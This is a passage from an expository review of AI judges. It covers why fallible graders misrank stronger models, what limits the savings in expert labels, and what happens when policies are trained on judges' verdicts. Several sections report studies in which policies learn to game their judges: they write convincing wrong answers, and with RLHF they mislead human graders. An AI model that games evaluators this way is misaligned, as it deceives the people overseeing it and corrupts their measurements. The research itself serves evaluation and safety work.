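In the middle column, a better model differs from the judge only where it is right and the judge is wrong, so it loses a mark for every improvement and the ranking reverses completely. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that this happens with any yes/no judge and any set of models that meet the same condition. With independent errors, the better models stay in the right order, but a real improvement of 30 points raises the score by only 6, and even a perfect model scores far below the copy.

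On questions with more than two possible answers, wrong answers match less often, which weakens the reversal. If the judge and a better model give the same answer to a third of the questions they both miss, the 70% model scores 70% and the 90% model scores 63%.

Real models meet the condition only roughly. Dorner and colleagues used Llama-3 70B's answers as the answer key to score ten leading models of mid-2024 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama was right on 79% of the questions. The resulting ranking was very different from the true one, but not a complete reversal.

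High agreement with experts doesn't rule out such errors. If 85% of a judge's verdicts are right, the other 15% could all be false acceptances for one model and all false rejections for another. A model that is right 70% of the time could then score 85%, while one that is right 90% of the time could score 75%. Agreement of 85% guarantees the right order only for models more than 30 points apart. Leading models often differ by a point or two, and Dorner and colleagues calculate that ranking them reliably on this basis would require agreement above 99%.

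### How many expert labels a judge can save

One remedy is to have experts mark some of the answers and use their marks to correct the judge. Suppose the judge accepts 70% of 10,000 answers. Experts mark another 200 and accept 88%, while the judge accepts 72% of the same 200. The judge seems to be 16 points too strict, so the corrected estimate of the model's accuracy is 86%. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. It removes the judge's bias on average, but the 16-point correction is uncertain because it comes from only 200 answers. A refined version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts correlate weakly with the experts'.

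The judge is worth using if it reduces the number of expert labels needed for a given precision. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model's answers, no unbiased method can cut the number of labels by more than half. Adding more of the judge's verdicts doesn't change this limit.

To see where the limit comes from, suppose a model gets 900 of every 1,000 answers right. Estimating its accuracy with a standard error of one percentage point takes 900 expert labels, because 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.01² = 900. A judge no more accurate than the model makes at least 100 mistakes per 1,000 verdicts. If it catches *k* of the 100 wrong answers, it misses 100 − *k*, so at least *k* of its mistakes must be rejections of right answers. At most half of its rejections are therefore correct.

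In the best case, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers along with 100 right ones. Everything it accepts is right, so the experts only need to find out how many of the rejected answers are right. But those 200 answers are evenly split between right and wrong, the hardest mix to estimate. The variance per label falls from 0.09 to 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, so 500 labels now give an estimate as precise as 900 did before.

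| How the judge makes its 100 mistakes | Answers it rejects | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects 100 right answers | 200 (100 wrong) | 500 |
| Rejects 50 right answers and accepts 50 wrong ones | 100 (50 wrong) | 722 |
| Accepts 100 wrong answers | 0 | 900 |

The best possible saving here is a factor of 1.8. By the same algebra, the maximum factor is always twice the model's accuracy, so it is 1.4 for a model that is right 70% of the time and approaches 2 only for a nearly perfect model. The table also shows that strict judges save more labels than lenient ones with the same accuracy. This is a practical problem because most of the AI judges in earlier experiments were too lenient.

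The solve-and-compare judge from the start of this section would be almost useless. On yes/no questions, it rejects 30% of the 90% model's answers, all of them correct, and accepts every wrong answer. Using its verdicts would reduce the number of labels needed only from 900 to about 857.

Even an unbiased judge with high agreement may not reduce the number of labels needed. If a judge accepted 90% of this model's answers at random, its average score would match the model's true accuracy of 90%, and 82% of its verdicts would be correct. But nobody could know in advance that the average was right, and checking it would take as many labels as measuring the model's accuracy directly.

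#### Savings in practice

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest factor by which real judges could reduce the number of labels needed on MMLU and on MT-Bench, where experts had compared chatbots' answers. The factor was below 2 except when leading models judged Llama-2 7B, a much weaker model. On MMLU, it was often well below 2. Earlier studies that used this kind of correction rarely gained more than the equivalent of 50% extra labels.

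Judges did better when they gave probabilities instead of plain verdicts. Using the probability that Llama-3.1 405B assigned to each answer raised the saving for every model. The saving rose slightly above 2 for Llama-3 70B, which was about five points less accurate than the judge, but stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The limit is looser when checking an answer is easier than finding it, because a judge can then be more accurate than the model it grades. If the judge makes a third as many mistakes as the model, the maximum saving rises from a factor of 2 to 6. The theorem also assumes that researchers choose the answers to label at random. Sampling from separate groups of answers can help, but in Dorner and colleagues' tests, adding a judge to this method rarely saved more than half the labels.

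### Ranking models without expert labels

Finding out which model is best takes less information than measuring each model's accuracy. In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) asked when an unlimited number of judges' scores, without expert labels, would be enough to rank the models correctly.

For right/wrong verdicts, one judge is enough to rank models if it has the same error rates for every model and is more likely to accept right answers than wrong ones. Even the invented grader from the first section, which accepts 70% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones on questions it cannot answer, would score a model with 90% accuracy two points higher than one with 70%. If each judge has the same error rates for every model except itself, two judges and at least four models are enough.

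With three or more score levels, the models' order can remain unknown even if the judge treats every model alike. In an invented example, a judge scores 100 answers from each of two models on a scale from 1 to 3. All its scores may be right, or it may give a 1 to a fifth of the answers that deserve a 2 and score the rest correctly.

| | Judge's scores (number of 1s, 2s and 3s) | Average if all scores are right | True scores if the judge is too harsh on 2s | Average if the judge is too harsh on 2s |
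|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20, 60, 20 | 2.00 | 5, 75, 20 | 2.15 |
| Model B | 36, 24, 40 | 2.04 | 30, 30, 40 | 2.10 |

Model B is better if the judge is perfect, and Model A is better if the judge is harsh. More scores from the same judge would not show which model is better, because the scores would be the same in either case. Vossler and colleagues therefore recommend stating what kinds of errors the judge is likely to make and testing whether the ranking holds under other plausible assumptions. If the difference between two models is large enough, their ranking will hold under most of these assumptions.

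The assumption that a judge's error rates stay constant across models is hard to meet when the models are better than the judge. In the yes/no example, the solve-and-compare judge falsely rejects none of the right answers from its own copy, 14% of those from the model that is 70% accurate, and 33% of those from the model that is 90% accurate. The rate rises because better models give more right answers that conflict with the judge's key.

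A judge's errors can also favour the stronger model. Zhou and colleagues found that a judge may catch far fewer of a strong model's mistakes than of a weak model's. If the judge accepted right answers equally often from both, it would rank the models correctly but exaggerate the gap between them. The stronger model would score higher partly because its mistakes were more convincing, so its lead would be weak evidence that the judge could recognise better work.

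### What a judge cannot tell apart

Both analyses start from verdicts, while *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) starts from the differences an evaluator can perceive. The paper partitions everything the evaluator might see into groups of items it can't tell apart. The evaluator must then give every item in a group the same verdict. A grader that can't distinguish a valid proof from a subtly broken one will accept both or reject both, whatever it computes from what it perceives.

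Mahran then compares the evaluator's partition with that of the model it tests. For example, an evaluator might read temperatures to the nearest degree, send the model a temperature, and pass any reply that it reads as the same degree. A model that reads to a tenth of a degree can receive 20.3 and reply 20.4, and the evaluator will read both as 20. A model that can't tell 21 from 22 gives the same reply to both, so it must fail one of them.

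This test, which Mahran calls the echo test, can therefore expose a model whose perception is coarser than the evaluator's, but it can't show how much finer a model's perception is. A pass shows only that the model's perception is at least as fine as the evaluator's, and Mahran proves that no other test the evaluator can grade would show more. Only an evaluator that draws finer distinctions can raise that minimum. Harder questions from the same evaluator won't help if it still can't tell good replies from bad ones. Several evaluators together may do better than the best of them alone, provided that each draws some distinction the others miss.

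The result covers a narrower question than who is the better solver. A program that copies its input passes the echo test perfectly but may be unable to do anything else. Similarly, a judge might tell two proofs apart without knowing which is valid, and Mahran's theory doesn't cover that kind of ignorance. The result also concerns what an evaluator can certify about a model that may be hiding its abilities, whereas a model that is trying its best may give a weaker judge plenty of usable evidence of its ability.

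### Predicting ability from solved problems

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found evidence about models' capabilities in problems they had already solved. When several models score nearly 100% on a test, their scores no longer separate them, but their written solutions still differ. The researchers tested whether those differences could predict how well new models would do on harder problems.

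To estimate each new model's ability, the researchers used models from the previous half-year, whose abilities they had already measured, as reference points. They kept the problems that the three best reference models had all solved, and gave AI judges only correct solutions to them. In the most successful method, the judge compared solutions from two models, and the researchers used the reference models to convert the judge's preferences into an estimate of ability. They checked the estimates against the new models' results on the remaining problems in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

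Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, this method's average squared error was 5.3 times smaller than that of a baseline using only test scores. The result did not depend on one particular judge. The baseline was weak, since it gave every new model the average ability of the older ones, and new models are usually better. Even so, neither having a judge score one solution at a time nor measuring simple features such as length beat it significantly.

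The success of these comparisons doesn't contradict the limit on saving labels. An answer key had already established that every solution was correct, so the judges didn't have to check and could look for signs of ability in how a model worked. Hiding the models' reasoning made the errors three to four times as large in coding, cybersecurity and science, which suggests that the judges relied heavily on it.

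Ranking models is also easier than giving reliable single verdicts, because a small advantage adds up over many comparisons. If a judge picks the better model's solution only 55% of the time, the better model will still come out ahead over 1,000 independent comparisons about 99.9% of the time. But if a bias makes the judge pick the better model 45% of the time, 1,000 comparisons will produce the wrong order just as reliably.

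When a judge is poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, a small bias can reverse the ranking of two models. If a judge accepts 70% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 69%, and one that is right 70% of the time scores 67%. If the judge accepted only 66% of the better model's right answers, perhaps because that model used unfamiliar methods, the better model would score 65% and the weaker one would still score 67%.

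Judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025 and wrote out long chains of reasoning. This seems to have happened because the models showed their ability in an unfamiliar way. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* reports that pairwise judging in mathematics and science failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten periods tested. Pairwise judging works while models show their ability in familiar ways, and a user may not know that this has changed until harder tests are available.

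### Judging research proposals

Some work has no answer key or set of harder problems to check a judge against. AI developers hope to automate some research on AI safety, which would require models to recognise promising ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with 92 pairs of research proposals, scoring models on how often they preferred the same proposal as an experienced safety researcher. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

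Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated them. At first the researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs, little better than chance. Baig and colleagues had them discuss their disagreements in twos and revise their scores, then kept only judgements made with strong confidence, which raised agreement to 68%. Keeping only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five helped produce the final 77%. The human figure therefore reflects research judgement only on clear cases.

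Fable 5's lead over chance is slim. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests, and the other 18 models all scored within that range. Fable 5's improvement with longer reasoning is better evidence that it had some skill. Its score on the pairs rose from 48% to 60%, and it also improved when it scored proposals one at a time.

Some of the models' errors had little to do with understanding research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

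A reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. The models also had no equivalent of the discussion that had improved agreement among the researchers.

Because the researchers' preferences serve as the answer key, a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks. Random errors in the key can't explain the low scores. If the researchers were all equally accurate and made independent errors, 77% agreement would mean that each was right about 87% of the time, and a model that always chose the better proposal would also score about 87%. Shared errors could do more damage. If the researchers all overrated a fashionable kind of proposal, a model that didn't would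 lose marks for being right, as the 90% model does in the opening example.

Testing this would require carrying out the proposals and seeing which ones produced useful results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested a different skill in a similar way, by measuring how efficiently models chose and interpreted experiments on eight AI research problems. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's results with less than half the computing power. This shows that a model can have good research judgement as measured by results rather than human preferences. It doesn't show that the TASTE labels are wrong, because designing experiments for a fixed problem is different from choosing which problem to study.

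## Training a model on the verdicts of a fallible judge

When developers train a model on a judge's verdicts, the judge's errors affect what the model learns, and the model may come to write more of the wrong answers that the judge accepts. The errors don't change the model if developers use the verdicts only to score it.

### From verdict to reward

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes several answers to a question, the judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A widely used method called GRPO gives each answer an advantage, which sets how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

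advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a policy writes eight answers to a question, two of them right. The judge accepts both right answers and one wrong one, so three answers earn a reward of 1 and five earn 0. Each accepted answer has an advantage of 1.29 and each rejected answer −0.77. Training therefore encourages the accepted wrong answer as strongly as the two right ones. If the judge had accepted or rejected all eight, every advantage would be 0 and the policy would learn nothing from the question.

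A model in training can often avoid false rejections by writing its right answers differently, whereas false acceptances reward it for repeating its mistakes. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by planting faults in a program that checked small models' decimal arithmetic. When the checker rejected right answers in a common format, the models stopped using that format and eventually did about as well as with a correct checker. When it accepted answers that were merely close, almost every wrong answer was getting through by about step 50 of training, and progress stalled. Accuracy could collapse completely even if the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start.

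Training on a fallible judge's verdicts can reward errors that the policy already makes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tasks whose tests let some faulty programs through. Three unrelated models wrote the same characteristic faulty programs before any such training, and the tests then rewarded those programs.

Random errors do less harm than systematic ones. If a judge accepts 70% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones at random, right answers still earn more reward on average, and the model slowly improves. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that the outcome depends on the judge's discrimination, which is the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. Training improves the model when discrimination is positive, stagnates when it is zero and makes the model worse when it is negative. At equal discrimination, false acceptances often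 did more damage than false rejections.

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the structure of a judge's errors matters more than their rate. This is a problem when a judge lacks knowledge, because its errors are unlikely to be random. A judge that misunderstands a topic will tend to accept the same mistake each time, so a policy can learn to make that mistake.

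### The gap between acceptance and accuracy

A judge accepts some right answers and some wrong ones, so the share it accepts is:

acceptance = accuracy × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − accuracy) × false acceptance rate

Subtracting the policy's accuracy from both sides gives the amount by which the judge overrates it:

acceptance − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × false acceptance rate − accuracy × false rejection rate

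For example, if half the answers are right, and the judge accepts 60% of the wrong ones and rejects 30% of the right ones, the gap is 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15. The judge accepts 65% of the answers when only 50% are right.

An unreliable judge can still have a gap of zero, because its errors can cancel out. If 80% of the answers are right, a judge that accepts 40% of the wrong ones and rejects 10% of the right ones will accept exactly 80% of all answers.

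The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the policy's accuracy is largest when the judge accepts every answer, and then it equals 1 − accuracy. A judge can therefore overrate a policy that is right 20% of the time by up to 80 percentage points, but one that is right 90% of the time by at most 10.

Chenyu Zhou measured how close training brings the gap to this limit. Zhou had Qwen3-4B answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without a reference, then trained it to favour the kinds of answers it had accepted. The model had to answer without reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy low. Zhou used an answer key the model never saw to measure its true accuracy on 1,319 test problems.

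| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Answers that were right | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Gap between acceptance and accuracy | 0.51 | 0.74 |

More than two-thirds of the final gap existed before training, because the judge was already very lenient. Training brought the gap close to its limit of about 0.80. The model made about as many mistakes as before, but they were more convincing to the judge. The wrong answers the judge accepted after training were shorter on average and neatly set out, with errors in the arithmetic.

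To check that the judge's verdicts were the cause, Zhou repeated the training but rewarded answers that were actually right. Accuracy then rose by 0.03, and the gap hardly changed.

The effect was much smaller for accurate policies, as the limit implies. When the models could reason at length and were right 76% to 88% of the time, the gap was only about 0.09 to 0.13. The effect also varied by chance. In five training runs with a different model, Gemma-3-12B, acceptance rose sharply in three and did not rise in the other two.

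### Why a panel of judges did not help

If training had only exploited one judge's quirks, other judges would have caught the errors. Zhou had several other models grade the same answers. The table shows the share of wrong answers each model accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.57 | 0.77 |
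| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 0.44 | 0.55 |

The policy had never trained against Llama, Gemma or the larger Qwen model, yet all three accepted more of its wrong answers than before. Llama's false acceptance rate rose the least, but its discrimination still fell from 0.27 to 0.08. These figures imply that it also accepted fewer right answers, about 65%, down from 75%.

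The three panel members unanimously accepted 55% of the final wrong answers, compared with the roughly 47% expected if their errors had been independent. Zhou attributes the difference to all the judges responding to how plausible an answer looks. Even a rule requiring unanimous acceptance won't reject an answer that looks plausible enough to convince every judge.

Using the panel's verdict as the reward raised the panel's false acceptance rate from 41% to 73%, and that of Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, from 56% to 85%. Accuracy did not change.

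### Making the judge commit to an answer

Zhou then changed how the judge reached its verdict. When told to solve the problem before scoring and to reject the answer if unsure, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate answer, which it could still see, it accepted only 1.2%. This second test used only 128 problems, so 1.2% is roughly one wrong answer. On the full set, a judge that solved the problems without seeing the candidate answers also accepted about 1% of wrong answers, along with 97% of right ones.

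The low rate follows from the limit described earlier. A judge that grades by its own answers cannot have a false acceptance rate above its own error rate on the same problems. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems when it worked alone, so the limit is about 7%. The judge that accepted 71.9% was far above this limit, so whatever its instructions said, the candidate answer must have influenced it and it can't have been solving the problems independently.

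Zhou trained the policy with rewards from the judge that solved problems without seeing the candidate answers. Across three runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The new reward kept the gap from growing, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed about the same.

The extra room to reason may explain part of the improvement. When the experiment was repeated with Gemma as the policy, the judge that solved the problems could write up to 2,048 tokens with reasoning switched on, while the ordinary judge was limited to 256 tokens.

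### When the policy is better than the judge

In these experiments, the judge was much better at solving the problems than the policy was. Both were the same model in the main test, but the policy had to answer without reasoning at length and got about 20% right, while the judge got 93% right. Future judges may be worse at solving problems than the models they grade.

Zhou reports some evidence on weaker judges from a programming task. A small model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and a judge selected one that it accepted. The gap here is the share of selected programs that the judge accepted minus the share that passed hidden tests. When a judge with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) committed to its own solution first, the gap fell from 0.38 to 0.23. For a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap rose slightly, from 0.59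 to 0.64.

Zhou did not test what would happen if such a judge trained a better policy, but we can infer it from how the judge gives rewards. Take the earlier judge, which solves 60% of the questions and accepts only answers that match its own, and the policy that solves those questions and another 30%. Suppose also that the judge always gives the same answer to the same question.

| Share of questions | Judge's answer | Policy's answer before training | Answer that earns the reward |
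|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Right | Right | The right answer |
| 30% | Wrong | Right | The judge's mistake |
| 10% | Wrong | Wrong | The judge's mistake |

The policy could earn the full reward only by copying the judge's answer to every question. The judge's acceptance rate would then rise to 100%, while the policy's accuracy would fall from 90% to 60%.

The limit on false acceptances gives no protection here because it is 100%. It depends on the judge's error rate on the questions the policy gets wrong, and in this example the judge gets all of those wrong too.

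Training on a judge's mistaken verdicts does harm only if the policy sometimes writes the same wrong answer as the judge. If all eight of the policy's answers to a question are right and the judge rejects all eight, every advantage is 0 and the policy doesn't change. A much better policy might seldom write the judge's wrong answer, although Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes are becoming more alike.

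A judge's answers may also vary between attempts. If it gets a question right 40% of the time and gives any particular wrong answer at most 20% of the time, the right answer still earns the most reward on average. Training could then make the policy more accurate than a single attempt by the judge. This won't help with mistakes the judge usually repeats, and the medical-image models repeated theirs in most of their fresh attempts.

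### What weak-to-strong training suggests

The inference assumes that a strong model will learn its judge's mistakes if they earn a reward. Researchers have tested a similar assumption in weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model (the student) learns from the labels of a weaker model (the supervisor).

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained models from the GPT-4 family on labels from much smaller ones. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

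share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (student trained on true labels − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75%, and the same student trained on true labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

Students almost always did better than their supervisors. On 22 sets of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it. The share was only about 10% for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. That task is closer to an AI judge's work, since developers use such predictions as rewards.

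In many cases, the students agreed with their supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, so they must have copied some of its errors. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted the supervisor's labels more closely. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the share recovered by 15 percentage points, but finding that peak required true labels.

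Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions reduced copying further. The added term raised the typical share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest supervisor and the strongest student.

In more recent theoretical work, *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) find that a student that learns in a linear way inherits only the errors it can represent. For example, a student that can only fit straight lines would ignore a supervisor's zigzag errors but learn a consistent tilt. The harm to the student therefore doesn't depend on the supervisor's accuracy alone. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's is 3 in one case and 6 in the other.

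Burns and colleagues found that larger student models inherited fewer of their supervisor's errors, although this theory might seem to predict that they would inherit more because they can represent more. This is possibly because the students saw limited data and the supervisor's mistakes were harder to learn than the task itself. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student trained to fit its supervisor's labels should imitate it perfectly.

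In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran a reinforcement learning experiment closer to the commit-first judge. They replaced some answers in the key with the model's own most common wrong answer to the question, so that only this mistake earned a reward on those questions. With up to 30% of the key wrong, most models did almost as well as with a correct key. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with as much as 70% of the key wrong, while Llama models did worse once half was wrong.

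This suggests that policies can resist a substantial number of rewarded mistakes. But Rahman and colleagues assigned wrong keys at random, while a weak judge would get many related questions wrong, perhaps all those that need a particular method. A policy could learn that pattern and apply it to new questions. None of these experiments trained a policy on the verdicts of a weaker judge that graded by its own answers, so it remains unknown how many of the judge's mistakes the policy would learn.

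*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) contrasts matching a weak teacher, which moves the student towards the teacher's behaviour, with training on a verifier's reward, which need not limit the student to the teacher's ability. On questions with one right answer, a commit-first judge rewards the student for matching a teacher, even though the judge looks like a verifier.

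### Whether judge quality or the gap matters more

A judge that reads the policy's solution instead of relying on its own can help the policy become more accurate than the judge, at least for a time. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and peaked at 72.6%, compared with 77.3% when it trained on a true answer key. Its accuracy then fell, but someone without the answer key would have seen only its reward, which kept rising.

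The decline came sooner when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning, and later when they added an opponent that criticised each solution. A weaker judge is both worse at grading and further behind the policy, so we can't tell from the earlier decline which of the two matters.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate them by training two small policies (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) against different judges, in 12 combinations of policy and judge. The judges answered yes or no without reasoning, and the problems were the same kind of school mathematics that Zhou used.

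Wang measured a judge's quality by its AUC, the probability that the judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect judge has an AUC of 1. The capability gap was the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy. For a judge with an AUC of 0.844 and a policy that is right 33% of the time, the gap is 1.69 − (−0.71) = 2.40. If this gap determined the damage, policies should take longer to exploit judges when the gap is larger.

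The table shows some of the results. Each judge began with a threshold at which it accepted 80% of right answers.

| Judge | Policy | Judge's AUC | Wrong answers accepted, start → steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |
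| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 27% → 89% | 33% → 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 22% → 54% | 61% → 61% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 55% → 99% | 61% → 47% |

Judges with a higher AUC tended to have a smaller eventual rise in false acceptances. Across the 12 combinations, the correlation between AUC and this rise, measured as a share of the largest rise possible for each judge, was −0.69 (95% confidence interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation with the capability gap was only −0.30, and its interval included zero. Within each model family, the larger judge had the smaller rise, but size predicted the rise poorly across families, as the two 7B judges with the 0.5B policy show.

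Wang also chose two pairs of policy-judge combinations in advance to test how quickly the policies exploited their judges. In one pair, a 0.5B policy with a 3B judge had a capability gap of 2.40, while a 1.5B policy with a 7B judge had a gap of 1.49. The larger gap was expected to give the 3B judge at least as much protection as the 7B judge. Instead, the 3B judge reached Wang's main threshold after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the 7B judge. The other pair also went against the prediction.

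These results favour judge quality as the explanation, but not conclusively. Wang had only 12 combinations of judge and policy, with judges and policies repeated across them, and could not formally separate the effects of AUC and the gap on the speed or extent of the damage. A further test on three new judges was also inconclusive. AUC correctly predicted how the damage would rank across them, but a random ordering would be right one time in six.

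Only one judge, Qwen3-0.6B, was smaller than its policy. It came from a newer model family and was almost as good a solver, scoring 58.5% to the policy's 61%. Its false acceptance rate rose almost to 100%, but so did that of the 1.5B judge used for comparison, so the comparison could not show whether the smaller judge did more damage. The study therefore provides very little evidence about policies that are much better solvers than their judges.

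AUC also measures how well a judge grades, which may differ from how well it solves the questions. Wang recorded solve accuracy for only two of the judges, so the results can't show whether the ability to answer the questions would have protected a judge.

Training on a judge's verdicts never raised any policy's average accuracy on new problems by more than about 4 points. The 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points when true labels were the reward, so the judge's errors seem to have reduced its improvement. The 0.5B policy made no detectable gain even with true labels.

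### People as judges

Human graders can also be misled. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on rewards that imitate people's judgements. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people to grade answers from before and after training. The 35 people who graded the reading answers had three minutes for each, and the 10 programming students who graded the programs had ten minutes for each.

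The reading task used two versions of the reward, one that imitated judgements of answers to this kind of question and another that imitated general preferences between chatbot replies. In the programming task, a program received the reward if it passed the two simplest tests, because the graders mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Verdicts that were wrong, before → after |
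|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After training, people approved more of the model's answers, but the answers were correct hardly more often. Wen and colleagues calculated the false acceptance rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise in those rates doesn't come from a change in which questions it missed. The programming students also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so reduced effort doesn't explain the rise either.

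These graders never took part in the training. The model learned from an imitation of human judgement, and it learned to exploit errors that real people also made. When the researchers instead rewarded answers that were actually correct, the model became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

The study did not compare graders of different ability, so it can't show whether more skilled people would have resisted better. The reading task's answer key came from people who had no time limit, which suggests that many of the graders could have found the right answers with more time. With three minutes to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, they may have been in much the same position as a judge that cannot answer the question.

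## Ways to reduce a verdict's dependence on the grader's ability

When a judge can't answer the questions it grades, developers can give it the answers, show it an argument, use a better checker instead, or correct its verdicts statistically afterwards. These remedies differ in how well they work once the model being graded is better than the judge.

### References from stronger models and from people

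In *No Free Labels*, an expert's answer helped judges most on questions they themselves had got wrong. Experts are expensive, so Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write the reference answers for 11 weaker judges in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*. The judges chose the better of two responses to each request, using five datasets in which people had already made the same choice.

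| What the judges had | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Standard prompt, no reference | 72.3% |
| Improved prompt, no reference | 73.7% |
| Standard prompt, reference written by the judge itself | 73.3% |
| Standard prompt, GPT-4o's reference | 74.0% |
| Improved prompt, GPT-4o's reference | 79.1% |

The weakest judges gained the most. Between the first row and the last, Llama-3-8B rose from 60.1% to 77.5%, while Llama-3.1-70B rose only from 85.2% to 85.9%.

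Whether the gain came from GPT-4o's knowledge is less clear. With the standard prompt, judges scored only 0.7 points higher with its references than with their own. The large improvement came with a prompt that told judges how to use the reference, for example by checking facts against it. References also helped when their writers were weaker than the judge. Llama-3.1-70B scored 80.3% without a reference and 83.4% with references from Tulu-2-7B, a much smaller and older model. A reference may help partly by giving the judge something concrete to compare answers with, even if it contains little that the judge doesn't know.

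Human-edited references are better evidence that knowledge matters, because the prompt stayed the same. When people corrected some of GPT-4o's references for a set of deliberately misleading pairs, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, and the newer GPT-4.1's rose from 86.7% to 88.6%.

A reference helps only if the judge uses it. Lee and colleagues found that judges often disregard references that conflict with their training. When the team tried false references that matched what the judge already believed, judges graded against these about as accurately as against the originals. Judges can therefore follow a reference when it doesn't contradict them, but they most need one where their own belief is wrong. They must still follow some references that contradict them, because the experts' answers in *No Free Labels* helped so much on questions the judges had missed.

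When nobody can write a reference answer, the judge can write its own, but its verdicts still depend on its competence. Lin and colleagues found that a self-written reference helps on questions the judge can solve and hurts on those it can't. Commit-first judging has the same weakness.

A reference can help a judge grade a policy that outperforms the judge, if the reference's writer is better than both. Otherwise the policy loses marks wherever it is right and the reference is wrong. In open-ended tasks, the policy may also lose marks for giving a better answer than the reference, since Shi and colleagues' improved prompt told judges to discourage content that went beyond the reference.

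### Debate

An argument can help a judge that has no reference answer, because checking a specific objection is often easier than finding it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted GPT-4o's answer to the question about two random primes, even though the answer overlooked the case where both picks are 2. If another model had pointed out that case, the judge would only have had to check whether the answer included it.

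Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. Their debates have four steps:
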